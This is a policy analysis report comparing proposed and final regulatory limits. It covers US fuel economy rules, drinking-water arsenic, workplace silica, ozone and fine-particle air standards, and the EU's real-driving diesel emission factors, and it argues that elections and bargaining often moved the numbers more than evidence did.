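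Both Trump-era rules ended up slightly stricter than their proposals. Regulators may have deliberately proposed weaker standards than they wanted, or their lawyers may have worried about defending an almost flat standard in court. In the 2021 round, NHTSA called its final choice "Alternative 2.5", apparently because it was a compromise between two of the numbered options in its proposal. Such a compromise would also have been easier to defend as a logical outgrowth of the proposal.

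Several of these numbers are not directly comparable. The best-known is 54.5 mpg, the fuel economy equivalent of a greenhouse gas limit set by EPA. It assumes that carmakers would meet the limit entirely by saving fuel, but they could meet part of it with better air conditioning, including refrigerants that trap less heat, which save no gasoline. The estimate for the fuel economy standard itself was 48.7 to 49.7 mpg. Comparing 54.5 with the 40.4 of the 2020 rule therefore gives a cut of 14 mpg, when the cut in the fuel economy standard was 8 or 9.

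The 2023 proposal ran to 2032, while the 2024 rule ended in 2031. If cars improve by 2 percent in a year and trucks by 4 percent, a fleet that averages 58 mpg in 2032 would average about 56 in 2031. The final rule therefore cut the proposal by about 6 mpg, not the 7.6 mpg difference between their end-year averages. Almost all of the cut was in the truck standards, because the car increases stayed the same. From 2027 to 2031, the proposed truck increases compounded to about 22 percent, compared with about 6 percent in the final rule.

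Laboratory mileage figures are also higher than what drivers get. TTNews' *Real-World Mileage Standard for New Vehicles Rising* put the 2024 rule's real-world requirement at about 38 mpg in 2031, up from about 29 in 2024. This gap may explain a disagreement about the newest rule. Roll Call's *Trump administration cuts mileage rules for cars, light trucks* (2026) describes 34.9 mpg as a modest increase on a 2024 average of 30.1. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Trump Administration Sued Over Fuel Economy Rollback* (2026) argues that the rule would let the 2031 fleet be less efficient than the 2024 one. If the 2024 rule's ratio of road to laboratory mileage (38 to 50.4) still holds, 34.9 mpg in the laboratory is about 26 on the road, below the 29 mpg for 2024, which supports the Center's argument. But the ratio may not hold, because the new rule treats electric cars and test adjustments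 differently.

### The deal of 2011

The 2010–2012 round is the clearest case of open bargaining. In the fall of 2010, NHTSA and EPA announced that they were considering a 2025 target of 47 to 62 mpg. Environmental groups campaigned for about 60, while carmakers warned that the top of the range would make vehicles too expensive and eliminate jobs. In July 2011, before the agencies had published a formal proposal, President Obama announced that 13 carmakers, which together sold more than 90 percent of the vehicles in the country, had agreed to 54.5 mpg. The United Auto Workers, the industry's main union, supported the deal, and so did California, which had its own power to regulate car emissions.

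Each side got something. Carmakers got one national program instead of separate federal and California rules, slower increases for light trucks in the early years, and a promise that the agencies would review the later targets midway. Environmental groups got a target far above the existing standards, though lower than the one they had campaigned for. The union got time to adapt for American factories, which relied heavily on pickups and SUVs.

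The agencies justified the 54.5 mpg figure with studies of engines, transmissions and costs, but those studies had supported a range that included almost every figure anyone was seriously proposing. The number came from the negotiations. It is exactly halfway between 47 and 62, though this may be a coincidence, because the White House had reportedly suggested 56.2 mpg a few weeks earlier. The agencies published their proposal at the end of 2011 and kept its main number in the 2012 rule, so comparing the two does not reveal the bargaining.

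### The rollback of 2025 and 2026

The most important step before the latest proposal was an interpretive rule that NHTSA issued in June 2025. An interpretive rule states how an agency reads the law, and the agency can publish it without taking comments. This one concluded that the ban on considering electric cars and credits applied at every stage of setting standards. Earlier rules had included electric cars in the fleet they used as a starting point, and the very high mpg values of those cars had raised the requirement for gasoline cars. NHTSA had already decided that it must leave electric cars out before the public could comment on a number.

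The December 2025 proposal lowered the standards starting with model year 2022 and then kept them almost flat. Lewis (2026), in a comment for the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, compared the yearly rates of increase. Compounded, the Biden-era increases for cars came to about 42 percent from model year 2024 through 2031, and the proposed increases to about 3 percent from 2023 through 2031.

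NHTSA's other main argument was that the existing standards forced carmakers to build vehicles that customers did not want. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation supplied evidence for this. NHTSA had expected plug-in vehicles to make up 15 percent of the market in model year 2024, but they made up less than 10 percent. Fourteen of the 18 companies that sold combustion cars fell short of their combined requirement for cars and trucks. The 2024 rule assumed that plug-ins would reach almost 34 percent by 2031, but a forecast the Alliance had paid for put the figure at about 25 percent.

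This is good evidence that the old standards were hard to meet, but it doesn't justify a standard of 34.5 mpg. A forecast of 25 percent instead of 34 would justify a slower increase, but it is hard to see why it would justify almost none. Congress also contributed to the weak demand by ending the tax credits for electric car buyers in September 2025. The case for a number as low as 34.5 therefore depends mainly on NHTSA's reading of the law. The American Council for an Energy-Efficient Economy, or ACEEE (2026), which advocates for efficiency, challenged that reading. It objected that NHTSA had left plug-in vehicles out of its baseline, and argued that the result was not the maximum feasible standard.

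Carmakers backed the lower numbers but objected to other parts of the proposal, in most detail to the small thresholds that determine whether a vehicle counts as a truck. NHTSA wanted to move many vehicles from the truck standards to the stricter car standards. For example, a vehicle would have needed a front approach angle of at least 28 degrees, which lets it climb steep obstacles, to qualify as an off-road vehicle. The Alliance asked NHTSA to wait for a new study, to accept vehicles that met three of the four remaining criteria or, failing that, to lower the angle to 18 to 20 degrees. It also wanted several years' notice of any reclassification and changes to a plan to end credit trading between companies. All these requests would have made the rule easier to comply with without changing the yearly increases.

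The White House finished reviewing the final rule on August 12, 2026 (Chemnick, *Final CAFE redo coming soon*, 2026). NHTSA's administrator signed the rule, *The Safer Affordable Fuel-Efficient (SAFE) Vehicles Rule III* (2026), on September 25, and the Department of Transportation released it on September 28. NHTSA projects a fleet average of about 34.9 mpg in model year 2031, compared with 50.4 under the 2024 rule. The rule's start date is November 30, 2026, according to PRIA's *Government Wants Your Opinion on SAFE Vehicle Rule III* (2025), a page on a site that tracks federal rules.

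The department estimated that the rule would cut the average price of a new vehicle by $1,300. The Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group, responded by citing NHTSA's own estimate that drivers would spend an average of $1,600 more on gasoline. If both estimates are right, the average buyer loses about $300 over the life of the car, though this depends on fuel prices and on how much weight buyers give to costs that are years away. Gasoline cost close to $4.50 a gallon when the rule came out, and the group argued that such prices would raise the extra fuel cost further. Five environmental and consumer groups sued on October 2.

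### A penalty of zero

By then the standards had lost most of their force. In July 2025 Congress passed a budget law that set the civil penalty for missing them to zero. Budget laws of this type can pass the Senate with a simple majority but must deal with spending and revenue, which probably explains why Congress removed the fine and left the standards in place.

The rulemaking list in NHTSA's *Corporate Average Fuel Economy* shows that the penalty had moved back and forth before. A company owes a set amount per vehicle for each tenth of a mile per gallon by which its fleet falls short. In 2016, NHTSA adopted an increase from $5.50 to $14. In 2019, under President Trump, it decided to keep $5.50. After a court ruling, it issued a rule in January 2021, days before he left office, that delayed the increase until model year 2022. In March 2022, under President Biden, it restored the increase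 starting with model year 2019.

A company that builds a million cars and misses its standard by 1 mpg would owe $55 million at the old rate, $140 million at the higher one, and nothing under the 2025 law. The law also removes most of the reason to buy credits, which companies use to avoid fines.

For more than a year, the official requirement for 2031 was still 50.4 mpg, but a carmaker could miss it without paying a penalty. NPR reported that the law had effectively defanged the Biden-era standards. Law360's *NHTSA Fuel Economy Regs Overhaul Crushes EV Ambitions*, summarizing experts' views, calls the new standards "seemingly inconsequential". The number could matter again if a later Congress restored the penalty, but under the 2026 rule that penalty would apply to a much lower standard.

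### Changes within a rulemaking and between governments

The next table compares each round's final number with the proposed number and the one inherited from the previous administration. Figures marked "about", except 49, are calculated from the yearly rates.

| Comparison | From | To | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal to final rule, 2018–2020 | About 37 mpg in 2026 | 40.4 | +3 |
| Proposal to final rule, 2021–2022 | About 48 mpg in 2026 | About 49 | +1 |
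| Proposal to final rule, 2023–2024 | About 56 mpg in 2031 | 50.4 | −6 |
| Proposal to final rule, 2025–2026 | 34.5 mpg in 2031 | 34.9 | +0.4 |
| Obama rule to Trump rule | 48.7 to 49.7 mpg in 2025 | 40.4 in 2026 | −8 to −9 |
| Trump rule to Biden rule | 40.4 mpg in 2026 | About 49 | +9 |
| Biden rule to second Trump rule | 50.4 mpg in 2031 | 34.9 | −15.5 |

Changes between proposal and final rule averaged just under 3 mpg, and changes between administrations averaged about 11 mpg. The size of the 2026 change is the least certain, because that rule also changed how the agency classifies vehicles and what it counts when it sets the standards. Even if a third of that change came from accounting, the two averages would still be far apart. Comments and White House review may have moved the targets slightly, but the targets depended mostly on who had won the last election.

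Carmakers dislike these reversals even when they like the new number. The Alliance told NHTSA that severe swings every few years put billions of dollars of investment at risk, especially for suppliers, who must commit money earliest. The notice requirement applies only to increases, so a president can lower a standard at any time but must wait to raise one. Biden took office in January 2021 and could not raise a standard before model year 2024. On the same timetable, a president who takes office in January 2029 could not raise one before model year 2032, so the 34.9 mpg figure for 2031 could not be increased unless a court strikes down the rule.

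## When does scientific evidence hold a pollution limit in place?

Fuel economy targets changed with elections partly because the law gives NHTSA four factors to weigh, and no outside body advises it on which target to choose. By contrast, officials setting limits for arsenic in drinking water, silica dust at work, and ozone and fine particles in outdoor air had a scientific body's advice or a formal risk estimate before they chose a number, so a reader can compare the two. In these cases the science usually made it hard to loosen a limit, but it did much less to settle which stricter number officials should pick.

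### Why the evidence gives a range

Toxicologists use the word "threshold" for a dose below which a substance does no harm. Many pollutants don't seem to have one. Suppose a lifetime's exposure to 40 units of a pollutant kills 8 people in 1,000, and the risk is proportional to the dose. Then 20 units would kill 4 in 1,000, and 5 units would kill 1. No dose above zero would be free of risk, so somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Risk estimates are also least certain at low doses, where officials usually set limits, because small effects are hard to detect among the other causes of disease.

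Laws therefore give officials a rule for how far to tighten a limit. For drinking water, EPA starts from the lowest level that water systems can feasibly reach and may loosen it if the benefits would not justify the costs. For workplaces, OSHA must find a significant risk and then reduce it as far as feasible. For outdoor air, EPA must protect public health and may not consider cost.

Regulators with access to much the same research have chosen different numbers. The European Union's workplace limit for silica is 100 micrograms per cubic metre, twice the American one. New Jersey allows half as much arsenic in tap water as the federal government does. For fine particles, the World Health Organization recommends an annual average of no more than 5 micrograms per cubic metre, the US limit is 9, and the EU will require 10 from 2030.

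The table compares the advice with the numbers that officials proposed and adopted. Arsenic is in parts per billion, ozone in parts per million, and silica and fine particles in micrograms per cubic metre. Asterisks again mark widely reported figures from outside the sources named here.

| Rule | Scientific advice | Proposed | Adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arsenic, 2001 | Well below 50* | 5 | 10 |
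| Silica, 2016 | 50* | 50* | 50* |
| Ozone, 2008 | 0.060 to 0.070* | 0.070 to 0.075* | 0.075* |
| Ozone, 2015 | 0.060 to 0.070* | 0.065 to 0.070* | 0.070* |
| Fine particles, 2006 | 13 to 14* | 15* | 15* |
| Fine particles, 2012 | 11 to 13* | 12 to 13* | 12 |
| Fine particles, 2020 | Advisers split | 12* | 12 |
| Fine particles, 2024 | 8 to 10 (majority), 10 to 11 (minority) | 9 to 10* | 9 |

### Arsenic: a limit that survived its own review

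The old American limit for arsenic in drinking water, 50 parts per billion, dated from 1975, before scientists had classified arsenic as a carcinogen, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Arsenic in Drinking Water*. In 1999 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, concluded that this limit was too high and that EPA should lower it promptly, but the committee did not recommend a specific new limit.

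Congress had already ordered EPA to write a new rule on arsenic in drinking water. In June 2000 the agency proposed a limit of 5 parts per billion and asked for comment on 3, 10 and 20. An EPA fact sheet on the rule identifies 3 as the feasible level. In January 2001, in the last days of the Clinton administration, the agency set the limit at 10. EPA's *National Primary Drinking Water Regulations* (2001) also set an unenforceable health goal of zero. The agency set the limit above that goal for reasons other than toxicology.

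EPA chose 10 because of cost. Congress had given it the power in 1996 to set a limit looser than the feasible one, and WaterWorld's *Arsenic Rule to Cost Water Systems Millions* reported that EPA used this power because it believed the costs of a limit of 3 would not justify the benefits. The table below shows the reasoning, with all amounts in millions of dollars a year. The $180 million comes from the GAO (2001), Congress's audit office, and the other totals are the widely cited figures from EPA's economic analysis. The last two columns compare each limit with the next looser one.

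| Limit (parts per billion) | Cost | Benefits | Extra cost | Extra benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 67 | 66 to 75 | – | – |
| 10 | 180 | 140 to 198 | About 110 | About 70 to 120 |
| 5 | 415 | 191 to 356 | About 230 | About 50 to 160 |
| 3 | 698 | 214 to 491 | About 280 | About 20 to 140 |

Going from 20 to 10 could just about pay for itself. Going from 10 to 5 could not, even on the most generous estimate.

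Both sides attacked these figures. Many utilities and towns thought EPA had badly underestimated the costs, which are highest per household in small systems, where few customers share the cost of a treatment plant. Supporters of a stricter limit pointed out that EPA had put a dollar value only on bladder and lung cancers. According to the GAO, EPA itself listed important health benefits it could not quantify. Cass Sunstein, a law professor who later ran OIRA, reviewed the numbers in 2002 and concluded that reasonable assumptions could support a wide range of limits, because the estimated benefits depended heavily on how analysts extrapolated from high doses and valued deaths decades away.

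The move from 5 to 10 fits the pattern of limits changing when comments contain evidence. EPA (2001) wrote that it had made many changes to its analyses in response to comments on the proposal. But EPA may have expected to choose 10 all along, since it had listed that number as an option from the start.

President George W. Bush's new EPA administrator, Christine Todd Whitman, then suspended the rule. EPA delayed its start by 60 days in March 2001, and in May extended the delay to February 2002. Whitman asked for new reviews of the health risks, costs and benefits. In July the House of Representatives voted 218 to 189 to stop EPA from weakening the limit. In September the National Research Council reported that the cancer risks were higher than EPA had estimated. It estimated that the lifetime risk of bladder or lung cancer was above 1 in 1,000 at 10 parts per billion. The panel that reviewed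 the costs found EPA's estimates credible.

On October 31, 2001, Whitman announced that she would not delay the rule further (EPA 2002), and the limit stayed at 10. Systems had to comply by January 2006. Nebraska and others challenged the drinking water law itself on constitutional grounds, and a federal appeals court rejected the challenge in 2003.

The new evidence explains why EPA didn't go back up toward 20 or 50, but not why it stayed at 10. If the cancer risk were twice EPA's estimate, the extra benefits of a limit of 5 would roughly double to between $100 million and $320 million a year, against an extra cost of about $230 million. By EPA's own method, the case for 5 had become much stronger. But Whitman had suspended a rule that industry thought too strict, and keeping it unchanged was probably the strictest option she could choose without angering either Congress or her own side.

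### Silica: the same number at both ends

Cutting or grinding stone, concrete and brick produces silica dust, which causes lung cancer and silicosis, a scarring of the lungs. OSHA's old limits, which dated from the early 1970s, were equivalent to about 100 micrograms per cubic metre in factories and about 250 on construction sites. The government's research institute for workplace health had recommended a limit of 50 in 1974. OSHA proposed 50 in 2013 and adopted it in 2016.

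Two Supreme Court decisions shape how OSHA chooses a limit. In 1980 the Court ruled that the agency must first show a significant risk, and suggested that a 1 in 1,000 chance of death would qualify. The next year it ruled that OSHA need not weigh costs against benefits, because Congress had told it to protect workers as far as feasible. OSHA estimated that about 85 of every 1,000 workers exposed to 100 micrograms of silica per cubic meter of air throughout a 45-year career would die of silicosis or a related lung disease. At 50 micrograms the figure was about 44, and at 25 it was about 22.

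A limit of 50 therefore still left the risk far above the Court's benchmark, and the health evidence alone would have supported a much lower limit. OSHA chose 50 because it concluded that employers could usually reach that level with water sprays and vacuum attachments, but could not reliably reach 25. Employers argued that even 50 was infeasible and that silicosis deaths were already falling, while unions pressed for more protection. OSHA kept the limit at 50 after receiving more than 2,000 comments and holding 14 days of hearings.

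Any bargaining over the limit could have ended before the proposal, because OIRA held the draft for two and a half years instead of the usual maximum of four months. But researchers had recommended 50 almost four decades before OSHA proposed it, so lobbyists are unlikely to have chosen the figure. The long review seems to have delayed workers' protection without weakening it.

OSHA did change other parts of the rule after the comments. It gave factories and foundries longer to install dust controls, and it expanded a list of construction tasks where firms can use specified equipment instead of measuring the air. Agencies can loosen a rule considerably just by postponing its deadlines, as EPA has sought to do for limits on PFAS, a family of long-lasting industrial chemicals, but the extra time OSHA gave was modest. In 2017 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears most challenges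 to national rules, rejected all of industry's objections. It agreed with unions on one point, that OSHA had not explained why it left out protection for workers whose doctors recommend moving them away from the dust.

Silica is the strongest example in this group of evidence holding a limit in place, although that evidence was as much about engineering as about disease. Changing the limit required showing that 50 micrograms per cubic meter was impossible to meet or that 25 was practical, and neither side did so.

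### Air standards: a review every five years, without cost

EPA sets national limits on six common pollutants in outdoor air. The D.C. Circuit's *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. EPA* (2026) describes the procedure. At least every five years, EPA must complete a "thorough review" of the research and the limits. Staff first compile the research into an Integrated Science Assessment. The Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee (CASAC), a panel of outside experts, reviews the standards and recommends changes about a year before EPA's deadline. The administrator then proposes a limit, takes comments and decides. Each main health standard must be "requisite to protect the public health" with "an adequate margin of safety".

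CASAC cannot choose the limit, but if the administrator departs from its advice in any important respect, EPA has to publish the reasons. NHTSA has no equivalent duty when it sets fuel economy targets.

In 2001 the Supreme Court held that EPA may not consider cost when it sets these standards. Companies and states have tried to get around this ruling ever since. In the 2026 case they argued that EPA must consider cost when deciding whether to revise a standard, even if it must ignore cost when choosing the new level. The D.C. Circuit (2026) held that weighing cost at either step would have the same forbidden effect. It also rejected the argument that a limit must be attainable everywhere, since Congress had provided for places that cannot meet a limit by letting EPA relax enforcement there.

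EPA still estimates the cost of each new standard, despite the ban on considering cost when setting it, because the White House requires an estimate for major rules. The administrator must ignore the estimate when choosing the number, but OIRA's economists and the president's advisers are free to read it. Jenner & Block's *NAAQS* (2026), a note by a law firm, describes the reviews as politicized because the level affects whether companies can build or expand plants.

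### Ozone: the same answer, four years later

Ground-level ozone forms when sunlight acts on exhaust and solvent fumes, and it irritates the lungs. The 1997 limit was 0.08 parts per million, but rounding allowed readings up to 0.084. Before the next revision, the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee (CASAC) unanimously recommended a limit between 0.060 and 0.070. In March 2008, EPA administrator Stephen Johnson chose 0.075.

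His argument relied mainly on experiments in which volunteers breathed ozone while exercising for several hours in a chamber. Researchers had clearly shown harm at 0.080, and he judged the evidence at 0.060 too limited. The advisers had read the same experiments, along with studies of hospital admissions in polluted cities, and wanted a bigger safety margin. Just before the announcement, President Bush personally intervened on a separate standard meant to protect plants.

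The D.C. Circuit upheld the 0.075 ppm ozone limit in 2013, partly because CASAC, the EPA's scientific advisory committee, had not made clear how much of its recommended range was a scientific finding and how much was a view about the right margin of safety. If CASAC had stated that people would suffer harm at 0.070 ppm, EPA Administrator Stephen Johnson would have needed a scientific reason to reject that finding, whereas he could reject a policy preference based on his own policy judgment.

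By then the next administration had tried to replace the limit. In January 2010 EPA proposed the full range its advisers had recommended, 0.060 to 0.070, and in July 2011 it sent OIRA a final rule at 0.070. EPA had estimated that a limit in the proposed range would cost $19 billion to $90 billion a year. On September 2, 2011, President Obama asked EPA to withdraw the rule, citing the burden on a recovering economy and the five-year review already due in 2013. Sunstein, who now headed OIRA, returned the draft.

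This is as clear a case of political intervention as any in the record. No court would have let EPA justify choosing 0.075 over 0.070 by citing a weak economy. But the revision was optional, so the president could stop it without defending any number. The ban on weighing cost limited what EPA could put in a rule but did not require EPA to finish one.

Unlike the optional revision, the five-year review had a legal deadline. Environmental groups sued when EPA missed it, and a judge ordered a decision by October 1, 2015. New evidence also came from another chamber experiment, in which healthy adults had breathing trouble and other symptoms at 0.072. CASAC again recommended 0.060 to 0.070, but this time it separated its scientific advice from its policy advice, warning that 0.070 might leave too little margin of safety. EPA adopted 0.070, the top of CASAC's range and the same limit it had sent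 to OIRA in 2011, before the White House delayed it by four years.

Coal companies and several states sued, as did health groups that wanted a lower limit. In 2019 the D.C. Circuit upheld 0.070 as the limit for protecting health. The first Trump administration reviewed it in 2020 and kept it.

### Fine particles: two readings of the same studies

Fine particles, or PM2.5, are specks of soot and other matter less than 2.5 micrometres across, small enough to get deep into the lungs. EPA set the first annual limit at 15 micrograms per cubic metre in 1997. In 2006 it kept 15, though its scientific advisory committee, CASAC, had recommended 13 to 14. The D.C. Circuit sent that decision back in 2009 because EPA had not adequately explained why 15 was protective enough. The duty to give reasons led to a different result than it did for ozone. In 2012 EPA lowered the limit to 12, within the range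 its advisers supported, and the court upheld it in 2014.

In the next two decisions, two administrators looked at largely the same research less than four years apart. In December 2020 the Trump administration's EPA kept the limit at 12. CASAC had not reached consensus, and some members thought the link between low levels of particles and deaths was still too uncertain. The administrator took the average pollution level in each of the main US studies that used monitors, and the average of those levels was 13.5. Since 12 was already below that, he saw no need to change the limit.

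In March 2024 the Biden administration's EPA adopted an annual limit of 9 micrograms per cubic meter for fine particles. The new administrator focused on the lowest long-term average in any key study instead of the middle of the averages across all of them. One study published after the 2020 review had found harm where the average was 9.3, and he set the limit just below that. He also gave more weight to studies that estimate exposure with models as well as monitors.

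| | 2020 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Figure the administrator relied on | 13.5, the mean of the studies' means | 9.3, the lowest mean in a key study |
| View of CASAC | Split | Unanimous that 12 was too high |
| Limit | 12 | 9 |

New evidence and a new way of reading it both contributed to the three-microgram cut, but it's hard to say how much came from each. The 9.3 study matters only to an administrator who thinks the lowest result should set the limit, and would have barely affected the decision of one who averages all the results.

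The change in CASAC's advice is also hard to interpret, because the new administrator dismissed the whole committee in 2021 and appointed another. But one of the two members who served on both committees had supported 12 in the earlier review and now considered it inadequate. That member had the same employer and presumably the same politics as before, so the new studies are the most likely reason for the change of mind.

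The advisers agreed that 12 was too high but disagreed about which limit between 8 and 11 to choose. Industry groups argued that EPA's own reasoning led to 10. The agency had acknowledged that a limit 15 to 18 percent above a study's average would generally keep exposure below harmful levels, which for a study average of 9.3 gives a limit of 10.7 to 11.0. EPA answered that it wanted to protect people living near the worst pollution in each area. The D.C. Circuit accepted this but was careful not to call 9 the only permissible choice on the record. It would probably have upheld 10 on the same evidence.

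### The attempt to undo the limit of 9

Industry groups and two dozen states sued over the 2024 limit, and the D.C. Circuit heard the case in December 2024. After President Trump returned to office, EPA asked the judges to wait while it reviewed the rule, and twice told them it intended to write a new one. In November 2025 it instead filed its *Respondents' Motion for Vacatur* (2025), which asked the court to strike down the limit that EPA's lawyers had defended a year earlier. EPA mainly argued that it may not revise a standard between five-year reviews without a full "thorough review", which it conceded it had not done.

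Vargas (2026), in *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA's 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard*, describes going to court as a way for EPA to avoid notice and comment. It would also have let the agency avoid justifying the change scientifically. To go back to 12 by rulemaking, EPA would have had to obtain advice from CASAC and explain why a limit that every member had called inadequate was now sufficient. EPA has never said that it went to court for this reason, but it is hard to see what else it would have gained apart from speed.

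On June 26, 2026, an appeals court rejected EPA's bid to abandon its tighter soot limit. The three judges unanimously held that Congress requires a thorough review every five years but lets EPA revise a standard sooner after a narrower review. Otherwise, they reasoned, EPA could not respond promptly to new research. The ruling leaves the tighter limit intact "for now" (Daly, Associated Press, 2026, *Appeals court rejects Trump EPA bid to abandon rule restricting deadly soot*).

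On August 28, industry groups and states asked the Supreme Court to take the case. *Industry asks Supreme Court to scuttle Biden soot standards* (Chemnick, 2026) reports that the companies argue EPA skipped the required review and should have considered costs. Kentucky's attorney general and other states also make the argument about the review in their petition. Accepting that argument would affect only revisions made between regular reviews. Accepting the argument about costs would matter far more, since every national air standard depends on the 2001 ban on considering them. Four of the nine justices must agree to hear the case, and the Court had not announced a decision by mid-November.

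Meanwhile, EPA has been slow to apply the limit. States don't have to plan how to clean up an area until EPA decides that it exceeds 9. *Judge gives EPA deadline to issue PM2.5 designations* (Guillén, 2026) reports that EPA wanted another year and a half to decide, but a federal judge in California rejected that in July and ordered a decision by early February 2027. *PM2.5 violations after D.C. Circuit ruling* (Jones, 2026) reports that EPA wrote to the states on October 2 to begin the process, but said it did not believe the standard should be implemented. Some states may ask EPA to discard readings from a common type of monitor that appears to read too high, which could bring places just over 9 back under the limit.

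The limit is 9 for now, and new factories already face stricter permits because of it, but no state yet has to clean up an area for exceeding it. If the Supreme Court declines the case, an administration that wants a looser limit will have to present its own interpretation of the studies to CASAC, the public and the D.C. Circuit, which EPA avoided doing in 2025.

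## How can a limit be loosened while its number stays the same?

EPA left its soot limit at 9 micrograms per cubic meter while it put off deciding which areas exceed it. Governments can weaken almost any limit without changing its number. They can change the test, phase the limit in more slowly, let companies average or offset their emissions, or postpone the start date. They nearly always give a technical reason, and if that reason includes a figure, readers can check whether the figure is large enough to explain the change.

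### The road test for diesel cars

Since September 2015, the Euro 6 standard has limited new diesel cars in the EU to 80 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre. Nitrogen oxides irritate the lungs and help to form ozone and fine particles. At first, carmakers had to meet the limit only in a laboratory. *The European Real-Driving Emissions Regulation* (ICCT, 2015), a research group's brief, reported that most Euro 6 cars emitted several times the limit in normal driving. Karmenu Vella, then the EU's environment commissioner, put the figure at more than 400 milligrams in written answers to a parliamentary inquiry (*Questions to Karmenu Vella*, 2016).

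The European Commission was already preparing a road test, in which a car carries portable instruments, when Volkswagen admitted in September 2015 that its diesels contained software to cheat in laboratory tests. As DieselNet's *EU* explains, the limit for the road test is the Euro 6 limit multiplied by a "conformity factor". With a factor of 1.5, a car may emit 120 milligrams per kilometre on the road, though the Euro 6 limit is still 80.

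The European Commission planned a temporary factor, to give carmakers time to redesign their cars, and then a lower permanent one, to allow for errors in the portable instruments. *NTE emission limits for RDE legislation* (2015), its note to national officials, estimated how large these errors could be. Inaccurate instruments might add about 6 mg/km, poorly synchronized signals 2 to 3, and drift in the gas analyzer 5 to 15. In the worst case, these errors add up to about 25 mg/km, which would mean a limit of 105 mg/km and a factor of 1.3.

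The Commission's officials thought even this was too generous. Unrelated errors rarely all reach their maximum at once, technicians could correct for drift after the test, and badly synchronized signals almost always make a car look cleaner than it is. Statisticians usually combine independent errors by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, which here gives √(6² + 3² + 15²), or about 16 mg/km. The Commission proposed a factor of 1.2 for the permanent stage, which allows that margin.

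In the note, the officials also questioned whether carmakers needed any margin. Instruments err in both directions, so without a margin, some clean cars would fail and some dirty ones would pass. The officials wrote that adding a margin to protect manufacturers would be done "for political reasons".

### The vote of October 2015

The Commission proposed a temporary factor of 1.6 along with the permanent 1.2. A committee of national officials could amend the proposal before voting on it. The European Commission's *Final minutes of the 51st meeting* (2015) list what each government wanted. The table shows some of these positions and the resulting road limits in mg/km.

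| | Temporary factor | Road limit | Permanent factor | Road limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 1.4 | 112 | 1.18 | 94 |
| Commission | 1.6 | 128 | 1.2 | 96 |
| France | Below 2 | Below 160 | 1.4 to 1.6 | 112 to 128 |
| Spain | 2.3 | 184 | 1.6 | 128 |
| Italy | 2.5 | 200 | 1.4 | 112 |
| Romania | 2.8 | 224 | 1.8 | 144 |
| Agreed | 2.1 | 168 | 1.5 | 120 |

Germany asked for higher factors without naming any. Several smaller countries, including Ireland, Portugal and Malta, backed the Commission.

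The chairman suggested factors of 2.1 and 1.5, but most governments thought this was too strict. The Commission then offered 2.1 and a permanent factor of 1.0, plus a "measurement tolerance" of 0.5 that it would review every year, so a car could still emit 120 mg/km. This time the committee agreed, though it also got extra time for larger vans and a clause keeping carmakers' emission control strategies confidential.

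Governments had bargained over the permanent factor before anyone called it a tolerance. The European Commission (2015) said in its press release that the factor took account of "technical margins of error", but these can explain at most 25 of the 40 mg/km that the committee allowed, and probably only about 16.

Later measurements also indicated that the 0.5 margin was larger than necessary. The EU lowered it to 0.43 before the permanent stage began. According to DieselNet's *JRC releases updated assessment on PEMS measurement uncertainty* (2021), the Commission's scientists then concluded that 0.23 was enough. That margin gives a limit of 98 mg/km, almost the same as the 96 the Commission had proposed in 2015. The factor for new models has been 1.1, or 88 mg/km, since September 2023.

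The temporary factor of 2.1 depended on how quickly carmakers could clean up their engines and had little to do with measurement. The Commission had little evidence about that pace. Three weeks after the deadline for its industry questionnaire, it had received four replies. ACEA's *Auto industry calls for a balanced real driving emissions proposal* (2015), a statement by the carmakers' association, asked for a "realistic" package. CLEPA (2015), which represents parts makers, said more specifically that the best exhaust systems could reach 1.6, but that many current models could not do so by September 2018, when the Commission wanted all new cars to comply. This was a good reason to give those models more time, and the committee moved the date to September 2019. It was a weaker reason to raise the factor as well, because some cars on sale already had low emissions on the road.

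Vella defended the compromise on other grounds, arguing that the road test might have started after 2017 if the vote had failed, and that 168 mg/km was still far below 400. He may well have been right that starting on time with a weak test was better than waiting for a strong one. Even so, the Commission accepted 2.1 because it needed the votes. One commissioner told the European Parliament (2016), "we could not convince the Member States".

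### Three cities go to court

Paris, Brussels and Madrid sued because they thought the regulation would stop them from restricting cars that passed the road test, and in December 2018 they won. According to the General Court of the European Union's *The General Court upholds the actions brought by the cities of Paris* (2018), the Commission had no power to amend the Euro 6 limits, which Parliament and the Council had set by law. The Commission was supposed to fill in the details of the test. The court also held that even if technical constraints justified some adjustment, one this large made it impossible to know whether a car met the Euro 6 standard, as quoted in Planetizen's *EU Commission 'License to Pollute' overturned by top European court* (2018).

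The Commission, Germany and Hungary appealed. Meanwhile the Commission proposed the same factors again, this time as ordinary legislation. Transport & Environment, a campaign group, saw this as an attempt to legitimize the loosening after the fact.

In January 2022 the EU's highest court overturned the cities' victory. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice sets aside the judgment of the General Court* (2022), the regulation governed which cars companies could sell, and cities could still restrict where people drove them. The cities therefore had no right to sue, because the regulation did not directly concern them. The judges did not decide whether the Commission had exceeded its powers. A national government could have raised that question without showing that the regulation directly concerned it, but most governments had wanted the higher factors.

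### A slower path to almost the same number

Until 2026, EPA limited greenhouse gases from new cars, alongside the fuel economy targets that NHTSA sets. In April 2023 it proposed that the average new car or light truck emit no more than 82 grams of carbon dioxide per mile by model year 2032. In March 2024 it adopted a limit of 85 grams, less than 4 percent higher. The table shows the standards for the years in between. All the figures are widely reported but come from outside the sources named here.

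| Model year | Proposed (grams per mile) | Final | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 152 | 170 | 18 |
| 2028 | 131 | 153 | 22 |
| 2029 | 111 | 136 | 25 |
| 2030 | 102 | 119 | 17 |
| 2031 | 93 | 102 | 9 |
| 2032 | 82 | 85 | 3 |
| Average | 112 | 128 | 16 |

A company that sold the same number of vehicles every year could emit about 14 percent more per mile over the six years than the proposal would have allowed. Almost all of the loosening came before 2032. EPA also phased out some credits more slowly than it had proposed, which loosened the rule further.

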